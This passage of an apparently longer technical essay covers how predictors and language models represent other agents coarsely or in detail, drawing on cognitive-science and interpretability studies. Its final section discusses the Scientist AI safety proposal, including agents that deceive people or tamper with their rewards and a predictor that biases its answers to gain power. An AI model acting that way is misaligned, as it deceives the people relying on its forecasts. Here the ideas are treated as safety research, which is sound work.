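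The result also covers only one increase in resolution, from facts that Alice and the predictor share to beliefs of her own. Both count as coarse agent models here because neither reproduces the steps of her thinking. Quillien and Taylor-Davies suggest that the principle is broader. A predictor could save resources by assuming that someone shares its concepts, such as the concept of an apple, as well as its facts. It might also assume that she reasons as it does until it has evidence that she doesn't. But their model doesn't include reasoning and has no signal for when that assumption fails.

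A learner may not find the best policy. Quillien and Taylor-Davies began their search with an encoder that kept all the evidence, then gradually strengthened the pressure to compress it, to avoid getting stuck on a policy that was better than similar policies but not the best overall. A learner that begins with no useful representation might get stuck on such a policy, so trained networks might not learn to switch even if the best policy does.

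Concluding that a bounded predictor learns to switch therefore requires three more premises: the coarse model reuses something the predictor already represents, exceptions are uncommon, and a signal that takes little computation identifies them. The platform change might meet all three conditions if the predictor could see who had read the notice, but the ambiguous letter doesn't clearly meet any of them.

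### Evidence from people

People are learners with limited resources who spend much of their lives predicting each other, so their habits are some evidence about what such learners end up doing. If adults always represented beliefs, they would decide whether someone knows a fact by working out what she believes and comparing it with reality, so judging knowledge should take longer than judging belief. Quillien and Taylor-Davies cite experiments in which people judged what someone knows at least as quickly as what she believes. These results fit the idea that people track knowledge by default, but they don't show what would make people go beyond it.

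In *Belief Neglect*, Nasvytis, Gershman and Cushman examined when people make full inferences about another person's mind and when they use a shortcut. Participants ignored other agents' beliefs when they could predict behaviour without them. This seemed to be the default, and participants became sensitive to beliefs only after training on a task that required them to infer beliefs.

This differs from the switching in the formal model, where the high-capacity observer reads the evidence in each case and records a belief when the case requires it. The participants' sensitivity seems to have depended instead on what earlier tasks had taught them. Training may have taught them to check for cases where beliefs matter, or it may have taught them to represent beliefs throughout that kind of task, which would be a change of default. An experimenter could tell these apart by training people on a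 mixture of cases that do and don't require beliefs, then testing whether they represent beliefs only in the cases that do.

*Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) studies which of an agent's many beliefs people mention when they explain what she did. It uses a model of the agent's mind to calculate how her actions would change if she had a different belief. This causal relevance explained people's choices better than how accurate or informative each belief was. For example, Alice's belief about the platform helps explain why she ran across the station, but her belief about the colour of the train doesn't. A predictor could use the same calculation to choose which belief to represent, but explaining an action is easier in one respect, because knowing what the agent did narrows down which beliefs could matter.

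People may also vary how much weight they give to someone else's point of view, rather than switching it fully on or off. *The division of labor in communication* (2018) describes growing evidence that at least some reasoning about other minds takes effort, but also notes some contrary evidence. In some theories, people start from their own perspective and adjust until the result seems good enough. In others, they combine their own perspective with the other person's, giving each a weight. The weighting theories don't explain why people use a particular weight in a particular context. For a predictor, the corresponding question is what should trigger the added detail.

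### Two systems for tracking beliefs

A different explanation of the human evidence is that people have two separate systems for reasoning about beliefs. Apperly and Butterfill (2009), in *Do Humans Have Two Systems to Track Beliefs and Belief-like States?*, proposed this to resolve a conflict in research on children. Most children can't say where a person with a false belief will look until they are about four. Yet when a slice of watermelon moved to a new box without an actor seeing it, 15-month-old infants looked longer if she then reached into the new box than if she reached into the old one. This suggests they expected her to act on her false belief.

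Apperly and Butterfill compare reasoning about beliefs to reasoning about numbers. Infants can keep track of up to about three objects. In one experiment, 14-month-olds who saw two or three objects go into a box tended to search that many times, but those who saw four tended to search only once. Adults who can't count because they are rushed or distracted are also precise only up to three or four. Apperly and Butterfill call such a restriction a signature limit because it helps identify which system produced an answer. They suggest that an efficient but inflexible system for beliefs likewise appears early in life and still operates in adults, alongside a flexible system that takes more effort.

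According to Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, the efficient system tracks relations between a person, an object and a location. It can therefore handle a false belief about where something is, but it should be unable to represent the different ways a person might think of the same object. For instance, it couldn't represent someone who believes that the morning star is above the horizon but doesn't realise that it is also the evening star.

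One test used a robot that was red on one side and blue on the other. An agent saw the robot move between two boxes but didn't see it turn round, so he had reason to think there were two robots. Participants should have expected him to look for the blue one in a box that was empty. Four-year-olds and most adults gave the right answer in words but looked at the wrong box. When the false belief was only about an object's location, even three-year-olds looked in the right place.

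These adults did not refine their answer in the sense used here, because they gave one answer with their eyes and another in words. A refining system would have replaced the coarse answer with the detailed one. The account does include a kind of trigger, because people use the flexible system when a task calls for deliberation or an explicit statement about beliefs. But the efficient system keeps running, and the two need not agree.

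The two accounts also differ on what a model that needs little computation can do. Apperly and Butterfill's efficient system can predict someone with a false belief about an object's location, while Quillien and Taylor-Davies's factive observer can't. If infants do track such beliefs, limited capacity alone doesn't force a mind to ignore them. Quillien and Taylor-Davies accept that infants and non-human primates pass some false-belief tests, but note that researchers dispute what the results mean. They claim that attributing beliefs is generally harder than attributing knowledge, and don't rule out that infants can do both.

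The evidence that adults track beliefs automatically is mixed. Low and colleagues describe an experiment in which people moving a mouse towards a ball veered towards where a bystander wrongly believed it was, although they had no reason to consider his belief. In another experiment, however, people with no reason to follow a character's belief were slow to answer an unexpected question about it. Low and colleagues also mention findings that a simultaneous second task may disrupt looking responses in false-belief tests, so even the efficient system may need some working memory.

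*Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task* introduced a test of automatic belief tracking in which participants had to use their own experience of a blindfold to work out whether an agent could see an object move. It found no sign that the agent's belief influenced participants' own responses. Earlier experiments may have measured where people direct their attention instead of what they infer about beliefs. Alternatively, participants may track beliefs automatically in simpler settings, but remembering the blindfold and applying that experience to the agent may have taken too much effort to happen spontaneously.

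Supporters of the early-mindreading account argue that there is only one system, which can represent beliefs from infancy. They think three-year-olds fail spoken tests because they also have to choose an answer and resist saying what they know. In one experiment that supports this view, 17-month-olds watched a thief replace a rattling toy with a silent one. The infants looked longer when the silent toy didn't resemble the original, which could mean they expected the thief to try to deceive the owner about which toy it was. That expectation would be beyond the supposed limits of the efficient system.

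Low and colleagues reply that the infants would have had to imagine a strangely incompetent thief, since he could have taken a rattling toy from a closed box without replacing anything. They also point out that the conditions differed in how often toys of each appearance had rattled. They argue against the early-mindreading explanation of children's failures by citing evidence that cultural differences in children's self-control don't match differences in their false-belief test results.

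The dispute matters for designing a predictor mainly because the two accounts differ on how much effort it takes to track beliefs. If tracking beliefs about locations is automatic and takes little effort, a designer could include it in the default model and keep the trigger for harder cases, such as mistaken identity. If even simple beliefs take effort to track, the trigger is useful for simple cases too. The evidence that people sometimes need effort to report beliefs seems firmer than the evidence that they track beliefs without effort, but neither shows which design would take a machine the least computation.

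### Copying other people or working out their goals

People also have to decide how much to model someone they want to learn from. Suppose a visitor to the station sees Alice run from platform 2 to platform 5. The visitor could ignore her and check the departure board, follow her, or work out why she is running. Following her takes little thought and works if they both want the 8:34. If the visitor wants a different train, following Alice may lead to the wrong platform, but the visitor could still learn where the 8:34 now leaves from by working out why she is running.

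*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) argues that theories of how people choose between learning from others and learning on their own should treat other people's behaviour as evidence about the goals and beliefs behind it. Earlier theories treat it only as a signal to be given more or less weight. Someone choosing a restaurant, for example, can follow the crowd or look around on her own. Whether she should follow depends on whether the crowd wants the same kind of meal as she does. Working this out takes effort, so people may prefer to learn on their own when the effort outweighs the expected benefit. They are more likely to learn from others when exploring for themselves becomes harder.

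This makes shared goals a problematic trigger, because the visitor needs to infer something about Alice's goal before deciding whether her behaviour is worth interpreting. The trigger therefore requires some of the inference it is supposed to avoid. An easier first question would help, such as whether Alice is likely to know where the train is.

Quillien and Taylor-Davies's simulations suggest that this easier question is sometimes enough. They reversed the hidden-item task, so that the observer saw which box the actor chose and had to infer where the item was. The observer knew whether the actor had seen the hiding and whether there had been a swap, but not the original or current location. The actor's choice was good evidence of the item's location if she had up-to-date information, but no evidence if she was ignorant or had missed a swap. The observer with a capacity of 0.5 came close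 to the ideal answer in all three cases, using representations optimised only for predicting behaviour.

They also describe a case in which tracking knowledge is not enough. Bob wants the valuable one of two items and wrongly believes that valuable items are red, when they are blue. He watches someone put a red item in one box and a blue item in the other, then walks to one box. An observer who didn't see which item went where, but knows about Bob's mistake, should choose the other box. An observer who can only classify Bob as knowledgeable or ignorant would either follow him to the wrong box or learn nothing from his choice.

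## Whether trained neural networks learn to switch

Even if switching is the best policy for a predictor with limited resources, training may not produce it. A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce a training loss, which measures how badly it predicts the training data. The argument that this process would lead a network to model people coarsely and add detail on demand has five premises:

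1. Modelling people in detail costs the network something.
2. Queries that need detail affect the training loss enough to shape what the network learns.
3. The network can learn a signal that picks out those queries.
4. The network's architecture lets it compute more on some inputs than on others.
5. No cheaper route, such as memorisation or amortisation, gives the same answers.

A network could model everyone in detail all the time if doing so took no extra computation, and it might never learn a detailed model if it could get the same answers with less computation.

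### The cost of detail in a dense network

Most language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A dense transformer uses every parameter to process every token, at about two arithmetic operations per parameter. A network with 70 billion parameters therefore performs about 140 billion operations to predict the next token, whether the question is which platform Alice uses or whether the ambiguous letter makes her resign. Leaving her memories out of the platform question saves no time. The usual training loss doesn't penalise arithmetic either, so it doesn't push the network to do less of it.

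Detail uses up a network's capacity in two ways. First, it takes up parameters, and those that store how people deliberate can't also store chemistry or French verbs. Switching doesn't free these parameters, because the network has to store the detailed model however rarely it runs it. Second, detail takes up room in the activations, the numbers that the network computes for a particular input. If they carry an account of what Alice is remembering, they have less room for everything else. Switching frees that room on queries where her memories don't matter. In a dense network, this is the main reason to switch, and it is a weak one if the activations have room to spare.

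A dense network could also do more useful work on harder inputs than on easy ones, if it reached easy answers in its early layers and its later layers then added little. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that Llama 3.1 models didn't use more of their depth on harder maths problems or on questions with more steps. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, found some exceptions when they tested models on chains of two to ten family relations, such as working out that a son's sister is a daughter. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. The effect was clearer in models that they had trained further on the task, especially when that training did not preserve general language ability.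 Training on a narrow task can therefore teach a network to vary how much of its depth it uses, but all the layers still run on every input.

### Whether rare queries shape training

Modelling people's deliberation would do little to improve a network's predictions of most text. Suppose that one token in 100,000 depends on the steps of somebody's thinking, and that a detailed model would save 1 bit of loss on each of them. Learning that model would reduce the average loss by only 0.00001 bits per token, so training would favour almost any other use of the same parameters. A training run of ten trillion tokens would include 100 million such cases, which would be enough examples to learn from. Whether the network learned the model would depend on whether it had parameters left after learning everything that reduces the loss more.

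If so, larger networks should be the first to learn detailed models. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on false-belief questions rose with model size in the Olmo2 family of language models. This is weak evidence, since size improves most abilities and false-belief questions don't require a detailed model. A more direct test would measure how much of the training loss comes from queries that depend on someone's train of thought.

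A cooking game provides better evidence that training builds models of other agents when those models are useful. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen and are rewarded only for the soups they deliver. Each agent was a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one moment to the next, and no part of it was designed specifically to model its partner.

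The partners differed in how long they had to wait between actions on two tasks, preparing ingredients and serving soup. In the main condition, the agent met many partners and could use an extra action to choose its partner's task. To use that action well, it had to learn which task each partner did faster. Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with one that always trained with the same partner, and with one that met the full range of partners but couldn't choose their tasks.

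They then paired the trained agents with 46 partners in five kitchen layouts, and used linear probes to test whether the agents' memories encoded the partners' speeds. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a baseline trained on random data. Their accuracy rose as the agents gained experience with their partners. It was highest for the agent that could direct a variety of partners and lowest for the agent that couldn't direct them, below even the agent that had trained with a single partner.

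Mon-Williams and colleagues compared separately trained agents, so their result shows that what an agent represents can depend on how it was trained. They did not test whether a single agent represents its partner's abilities only when it has to allocate work. A partner's speed at two tasks is also a coarse description that leaves out how the partner thinks. The probe results call for caution too, because a probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. The agent trained with a single partner never needed to tell partners apart, yet its memory still carried some information about their speeds.

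### A signal that a belief is out of date

A network can add detail in the right places only if its activations distinguish the queries that need it. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could predict the relative difficulty of problems from language models' activations, and that a probe trained on problems in one language also worked in others. This gives some reason to think that activations might also distinguish the queries that need detail. But difficulty is a poor guide to whether detail would help, since the query about the missed notice looked easy but needed more detail.

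Language models do seem to have a more specific signal for beliefs. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, studied it mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers. In one of their stories, a woman sees a food truck on one street, and its owner moves it to another street either while she watches or after she has left. The model has to predict where she would go to find it. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information forward from earlier tokens. Sahin and colleagues copied the output of one head at a time from the model's run on one version of a story into its run on another, and measured how the answer shifted.

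One group of heads, concentrated in layers 29 to 35, signalled whether the woman's belief differed from the facts, and a largely separate group in layers 36 to 46 retrieved the truck's location. The signal affected what the later heads attended to. When Sahin and colleagues removed the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories from the activations, the later heads drew more on the truck's current location than on its old one, even though the woman hadn't seen it move. When they added that difference to true-belief stories, the heads drew more on the old location.

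The signal isn't specific to minds. Much the same heads responded when the question was about an outdated photograph, or about a variable in a Python program that kept its old value after the original changed. The signal taken from the photograph stories shifted the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than the signal taken from the belief stories did.

A dense network runs the heads on every input, whether or not anyone has a false belief, but their output differs between the two cases. The network answers from the current facts when the belief is up to date and from the older information when it isn't, much as the best high-capacity observer does in the hidden-item task. This may save very little, because the network has usually stored the older information already.

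Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model stores such information. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which two characters each fill a container with a different drink, then asked what one of them believes a container holds. As the model processes the story, it labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance, and stores the character and container labels with the drink. It then uses the labels of the character and container in the question to find the matching drink. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback, and suggest that models learn it because they process the story before they see the question. If the story states whether one character can see the other, the model also runs a further lookback, which can add what the observed character did to the observer's beliefs. This step depends on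 what the text says about who can see whom, not on whether a belief is false.

In these stories, then, the model stores the relevant links before the query appears and then retrieves them selectively. Probe results are consistent with this. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on false-belief stories in which probes on two small models could separately decode the main character's belief and the true state of the world.

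It is less clear what models do when nobody's beliefs matter. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) distinguish deciding whether a situation calls for modelling minds from modelling them correctly. They argue that benchmarks and probes test only the second, because the stories make it obvious that a mind is relevant. The belief stories in the Sahin and Prakash studies also end with a question that depends on what a character believes, so they don't show whether a model tracks Alice's beliefs while summarising a timetable that happens to mention her. The selection the researchers found was between two coarse descriptions, the facts and a belief about the facts, and neither group looked for steps of anyone's deliberation.

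### Architectures that can spend more time

Some networks do less arithmetic on easier inputs. With early exit, a network makes a prediction partway through its layers and stops if the prediction is confident enough. With mixture-of-depths, a small learned component at some layers selects which tokens the layer will process, and the rest skip it. Like other triggers based on uncertainty, early exit fails when an early layer is confident but wrong, because the network still stops there.

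The most familiar mechanism is written reasoning, in which a model produces text before it answers. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the query and produces a first token of reasoning.
2. It adds that token to the text and runs all its layers again to produce the next one, which can build on everything it has written so far.
3. At each step, it gives some probability to a special marker that ends the reasoning. When it produces the marker, it moves on to the answer.
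4. During training, the model attempts many problems. Reinforcement learning makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely, including the marker that ended the reasoning.

The probability of continuing acts as a learned trigger. For the network with 70 billion parameters, 100 tokens of reasoning take about 14 trillion operations and 5,000 tokens take about 700 trillion, not counting the extra computation for attending to longer text. Written reasoning also removes the limit that a fixed number of layers places on sequential steps. A model could use these steps to work out which phrase in the letter catches Alice's eye, what the phrase reminds her of and what she then considers.

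With this architecture, whoever runs the model waits longer when it computes more, but training does not necessarily penalise the extra time. If the reward depends only on correct answers, stopping early on an easy query does not increase it. Training favours brevity only if it penalises length or cuts off long attempts.

### Whether reasoning models spend more on harder questions about people

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, found that reasoning models used significantly more tokens on questions about mental states than on factual questions about the same kind of story. The extra tokens didn't reliably improve the answers, and on the benchmark used in the paper, the models used more tokens when they were wrong than when they were right.

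When Kim and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3-mini from low to high, its accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its accuracy on the easier true-belief stories fell from 65.5% to 28.5%. The average stayed at 64%. With more effort, the model seems to have attributed false beliefs to characters whose information was up to date. If it treated Alice the same way, it would predict that she would go to platform 2 even if she had read the notice.

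In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on Hi-ToM, a benchmark with questions up to fourth order, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks an object is. DeepSeek-R1 gave long, wrong responses more often as the order rose. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at its lowest effort setting to 69.3% at its highest. Some of the errors may be responses that were cut off before they reached an answer. The study generally limited output to 2,048 tokens, which is about 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, and R1's errors clustered at that length.

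Gong and colleagues also tested Slow-to-Fast, an external control on how long a model reasons. A program counts how often the model writes "wait", a word that tends to introduce another round of checking. When the count passes a threshold, the program ends the reasoning and makes the model answer. On Hi-ToM, this raised the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 57.1% to 70.1%, but Qwen3-32B only went from 68.0% to 68.2%. On an easier benchmark, it made little difference to most models and lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 62.6%. These results show that stopping at a better time can help, although some of the gain could come from answering before the output limit. They don't show that models learn when to stop, because the researchers imposed the rule. The rule also cuts long computations short, whereas refinement would start one where a quick answer would fail.

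Another difficulty is that a question can sound harder than it is. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called effective order. It takes the latest event in the story that settles each layer's belief in a nested question, and counts how many of these events are distinct. Suppose two stories are followed by the same question, which asks where Alice thinks Ben thinks the train will leave from. In the first story, Alice and Ben hear the only announcement together, so one event settles both layers and the effective order is 1. In the second, Alice sees Ben leave after the first announcement and then hears another. Her own belief depends on the second announcement and her view of Ben's belief depends on the first, so the effective order is 2.

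Only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions have an effective order of 4, and 89 have an effective order of 1 or 2. R1's longer answers to these questions may therefore reflect their wording more than the reasoning they require. You et al. wrote new questions whose effective order matches their wording. When GPT-6 Sol had to answer directly, it got 92% of the first-order questions right but only 32.5% of the fourth-order ones, so questions that do require reasoning about nested beliefs are hard even for a recent model.

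Evidence from everyday situations is more favourable. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, asked 120 people to choose the better of two explanations for what happened in short stories, and gave the same 160 items to language models. Reasoning models tended to write more on the items that took people longer. After controlling for item length, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven models. The correlation was 0.20 for a model without special training in reasoning that was prompted to think step by step. This was not significantly different from the result for its reasoning counterpart, so the pattern may not come from training in reasoning. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the reasoning budget of two GPT-OSS models did not affect how closely their effort followed people's.

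Reasoning models vary how much they compute, partly in line with the difficulty of the question. But they can use extra tokens to reread the story, compare answer options or repeat themselves, so using more tokens doesn't imply a more detailed model of a person.

### Memorisation and amortisation

A network could also answer hard queries about people well without ever simulating them. It could memorise common situations, or it could amortise the problem by learning to predict answers directly from queries. It wouldn't need simulations to learn this if its training data included enough letters like Alice's, along with what their readers did.

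*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that during reinforcement learning on questions about beliefs, one small model's accuracy rose from 41% to 79% while its responses became 88% shorter. The model had apparently learned implicit rules that gave the right answers with almost no written reasoning. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, kept its responses about as long, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8% when it received that model's reasoning. The same training can therefore produce a shortcut in one network and useful intermediate steps in another.

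Simple memorisation explains the belief-tracking evidence less well. If Qwen had only memorised well-known false-belief stories, it should not have used the same heads for Python programs. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that their stories have a regular structure, so Qwen may have learned a more abstract template instead.

Some questions that seem to require deep reasoning about minds can be solved exactly with little computation. You et al. had a language model convert each story once into a list of who observed what and who knew about it. A short program then answered every nested question by searching the list for the latest relevant event, without simulating anyone's thinking. With GPT-6 Sol, this method answered 76% of the fourth-order narrative questions correctly, compared with 42% for step-by-step reasoning. A network that learned something similar would not need a detailed agent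 model for these questions.

Amortisation becomes harder as the number of relevant cases grows. If Alice's decision depended on which of 50 phrases she noticed and which of 200 memories it triggered, there would be 10,000 combinations, and a network could learn them from examples. If each memory triggered another until she had recalled four, there would be up to 80 billion. The network would then have to compute the steps or find a regularity that made most of them irrelevant. Such regularities may be common. Many different trains of thought could lead Alice to resign, and an approximate mapping might be accurate enough that learning a better one would barely reduce the training loss.

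### An experiment to separate the explanations

A network that answers correctly might be switching, always running a detailed model, or have amortised the whole problem. A researcher could tell these apart by training a network on simulated commuters whose thinking she controls. Each commuter reads a letter, notices a phrase that reminds them of an event, and decides whether to resign. The simulator records every step, but the network is given only the commuter's history, the letter and what the commuter did.

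The test queries would come in pairs. Both queries in a pair would contain the same letter and history, and ask whether she will be at her desk on Monday. In one version her contract ends on Friday, so the letter can't affect the answer. In the other the contract continues, and the answer depends on what she remembers. The question and the facts about the contract have to come before the letter. Otherwise the network would process the letter before it had the information that determines whether the letter matters, and even a network capable of switching might work out her reaction in case it was needed.

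The researcher would then use probes to look for the recalled memory in the network's activations. Where a probe found it, she would replace it with the memory from another case and check whether the network's forecast changed as the simulator says it should. She would also test the network on longer trains of thought than any in its training data, allowing it to reason in writing so that a lack of layers wouldn't decide the result. The three explanations predict different results:

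| Test | Switching | Always-on detailed model | Amortisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a probe find the memory when the contract is ending? | No | Yes | No |
| Does a probe find it when the contract continues? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does replacing the memory change the forecast when the contract continues? | Yes | Yes | There is no memory to replace |
| Does accuracy hold up on longer trains of thought? | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

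The replacement test matters because a probe might compute the memory from the letter itself, or find information that the network never uses. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the network lacks the memory, since the network could represent it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The researcher could reduce this problem by checking that the same probe succeeds on the paired query where the contract continues.

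She could also vary the pressure to leave out detail, by training some copies of the network with less room in their activations or a larger penalty for long reasoning. If networks switch because of this pressure, switching should be more common in those copies, and a copy with ample room and no penalty might run the detailed model all the time. Token counts could miss extra computation inside the layers, so she would also need a second measure of effort. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) measures the share of tokens whose predictions keep changing until the deeper layers, which correlated strongly with accuracy on maths and science problems.

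A network might also change its approach during training. It could start by working through each commuter's memories and later learn a shortcut for common letters, keeping the longer computation for unusual ones. The researcher would therefore have to repeat the tests at several points in training and report the results for common and unusual letters separately.

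## What it means to say a model contains no detailed agents

If a network does switch, whether it seems to contain a detailed model of Alice depends on which question it is answering when someone examines it. A researcher who examines its activations during the platform question will find only her habit, and may report that the network contains no detailed agents. A colleague who does so during the question about the letter may find a phrase, a memory and a decision. Both can be right, because "contains" has several meanings.

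### Stored, running and available

A model stores a detailed agent if its parameters, or files kept alongside them, encode the steps of that agent's thinking. The steps count as encoded only if a general method with no information about the agent built into it can recover them.

A model runs a detailed agent on a query if, while answering, it goes through states that correspond to steps of the agent's thinking, and those states affect each other and the answer as they would in the agent. The experiment with simulated commuters tests for this by replacing the recalled memory and checking whether the forecast changes.

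A detailed agent is available in a model if at least one permitted query would make the model run it. A query is permitted if the system's operators allow it and it stays within any limits they set on length and computation.

Suppose a predictor has Alice's commuting records and some general findings about how people read and remember, and can write programs. Nothing in it encodes how she would deliberate over a letter. When someone asks which train platform she will use, it looks up her habit, so it neither stores nor runs a detailed model of her. When someone asks whether a letter will make her resign, it writes a program that simulates her reading it, fills in memories that fit her records, and runs the program. The predictor could already have built this detailed simulation when it answered the platform question.

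Other predictors are harder to classify. A network that learned to simulate commuters might store a general procedure for deliberation without any particular person's memories. It would store a template for detailed agents but not Alice, so anyone who claims that a model stores no detailed agents needs to say whether templates count.

The claim also needs to specify which queries it covers. Let R(q) mean that the model runs a detailed agent when it answers query q. "This model runs no detailed agents" could then mean any of the following:

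- **On this query:** R(q) is false for the query in hand.
- **On typical queries:** the probability of R(q), for a query from ordinary use, is at most some small number ε.
- **On every permitted query:** R(q) is false for every q in the permitted set.

If a model used the same resolution on every query, checking one query would settle all of these. If a model refines on demand, the answers can differ, and only the claim about every permitted query rules out availability. For example, suppose a service answers a billion queries a day and one in a thousand makes it run a detailed agent. The claim about typical queries is then true with ε at 0.001, even though the service runs a million detailed agents a day.

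### Files, generators and laptops

Suppose an engineer writes a detailed simulation of Alice, compresses it and saves the file. The bits look almost random, but a standard decompression program that contains no information about Alice can recover the simulation, so the file stores her. Decompressing the file only produces the text of a program and doesn't run her. If the file is in an archive that can copy files but can't execute them, no query will ever run her. A system can therefore store a detailed agent that isn't available in it.

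The recovery method must not contain information about the agent, because otherwise it could recover anything from anything. For any random file, there is a second file of the same length that turns it into the simulation of Alice when a program combines the two bit by bit. But to choose that second file, someone must already have the simulation. A similar problem arises in deciding whether a system is running a program. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), the philosopher John Searle argued that on the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's steps. The person matching molecules to steps would have to supply all the information about what WordStar does.

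A program that generates code only when called can still store a simulation of Alice. It does if it always builds the same simulation from the number 4,817, since it is then a kind of compressed file, but not if it builds the simulation from records that arrive with the query. An extreme case is a short program that writes out every possible program in order of length. Its list includes the simulation of Alice, but the number needed to pick it out is about as long as the simulation itself, so the short program doesn't store her in any useful sense.

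A new laptop neither stores nor runs any detailed agents. But it can run any program that fits in its memory, so anyone who can load a detailed description of Alice can use the laptop to simulate her in detail.

| System | Stores a detailed Alice? | Runs her? | Is she available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor answering the platform question | No | No | Yes |
| The same predictor answering the letter question | Only if it keeps the program | Yes | Yes |
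| Compressed simulation in an archive that can't execute files | Yes | No | No |
| Computer with a generator that rebuilds her from a fixed number | Yes | Only when someone calls the generator and runs the result | Yes |
| New laptop | No | No | Yes, if the user supplies her description |

### Is availability trivial?

One objection is that the claim that no permitted query makes the model simulate a detailed agent is false of any system flexible enough to be useful. A world model that can work out what a program will print could simulate any agent whose program appears in the query. If detailed agents are available in every laptop in this sense, saying that they are available in a particular model may seem uninformative.

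The objection is correct if users can put anything they like in a query. But the laptop's user has to supply all of Alice, while the predictor's user supplies a question and some evidence and the predictor does the rest. Comparing two lengths gives a rough measure of this difference:

share supplied by the model = 1 − L_M / L_0

L_0 is the length of the shortest program that makes a blank computer run the detailed agent. L_M is the length of the shortest query that makes the model run it. For the laptop the two lengths are equal, so its share is zero. Suppose the shortest program for a detailed Alice takes up a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, and the predictor needs a 100,000-bit message (about 2,000 words) with her letter and records. The predictor's share is then about 99.999%.

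A limit on query length therefore makes availability informative. If a query can hold at most 100,000 bits and the system remembers nothing between queries, no user can supply a gigabyte-sized description of Alice. If the system runs a model of Alice that detailed, most of the detail must come from somewhere other than the query.

The measure is vague. No general method can find the shortest program for a task, so in practice both lengths are estimates. L_0 depends on what counts as a blank computer, because a computer that came with a library of human psychology would need a much shorter program. L_M depends on how closely the simulation has to resemble the real Alice, since a few words might be enough to produce someone roughly like her.

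Dividing credit for the details between the query and the model is also partly arbitrary. If the query includes Alice's diary, a model that understands people could infer much of how she thinks, while a laptop could do little with it. Those details depend on both the diary and the model. Other details may come from neither, as when the predictor has no information about what Alice remembers and chooses a memory at random. The formula credits that choice to the model. The measure can still distinguish a laptop from a predictor that produces a detailed person in response to a short question.

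### What the designers of Scientist AI claim

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system with two parts. The world model generates theories about what causes what, and gives more weight to theories that are short and fit the data. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the answer's probability, averaging over the theories.

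The claim about agency in the Scientist AI proposal rests on three properties, each a matter of degree: intelligence, affordances (the ways a system can act on the world) and goal-directedness. A goal-directed system prefers some outcomes to others, all else being equal. Scientist AI should have intelligence but very limited affordances and no goals. It should keep no memory between queries, and its training should never reward it for the effects of its answers.

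They expect the system to understand agents that deceive people or tamper with their own rewards, and to predict what those agents will do, so they do not claim that it represents no agents. In the formal safety case that followed, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) likewise write that the ideal probabilities the system learns to approximate "may contain latent models of malicious agents without being one".

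The 2026 design can also add detail on demand. The predictor assigns probabilities to true-or-false statements, including statements about people's thoughts, which nobody can observe directly. It can answer at once, or a component called the Explainer can first propose intermediate statements. For Alice's letter, these might be that she noticed a cold phrase and that it reminded her of a colleague. The predictor samples whether each statement is true, makes a forecast from the result, and averages the forecasts over several samples. If the statements follow the steps of her thinking, this slower method is a refinement.

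The 2025 proposal also allows extra computation at run time to find short explanations that make a forecast less uncertain. Like other triggers based on uncertainty, this could fail in the case of the missed notice.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) describes the causal world model as implicit in the part that estimates probabilities until a generator draws out the relevant pieces. This is close to saying that the detail is available but not yet running.

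### How rare agentic predictors are

The designers also argue that training is unlikely to turn the predictor into an agent by accident. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates this with Go. If only one move in a hundred is good enough at each turn, and a player needs about a hundred such moves to win, a player who moves at random wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The negative base-2 logarithm of this probability is about 664 bits, and Bengio proposes using such scores to measure how agentic a system is. A predictor that biased its answers to gain power would also have to get many choices right, so the share of possible predictors that do this shrinks exponentially as the score rises.

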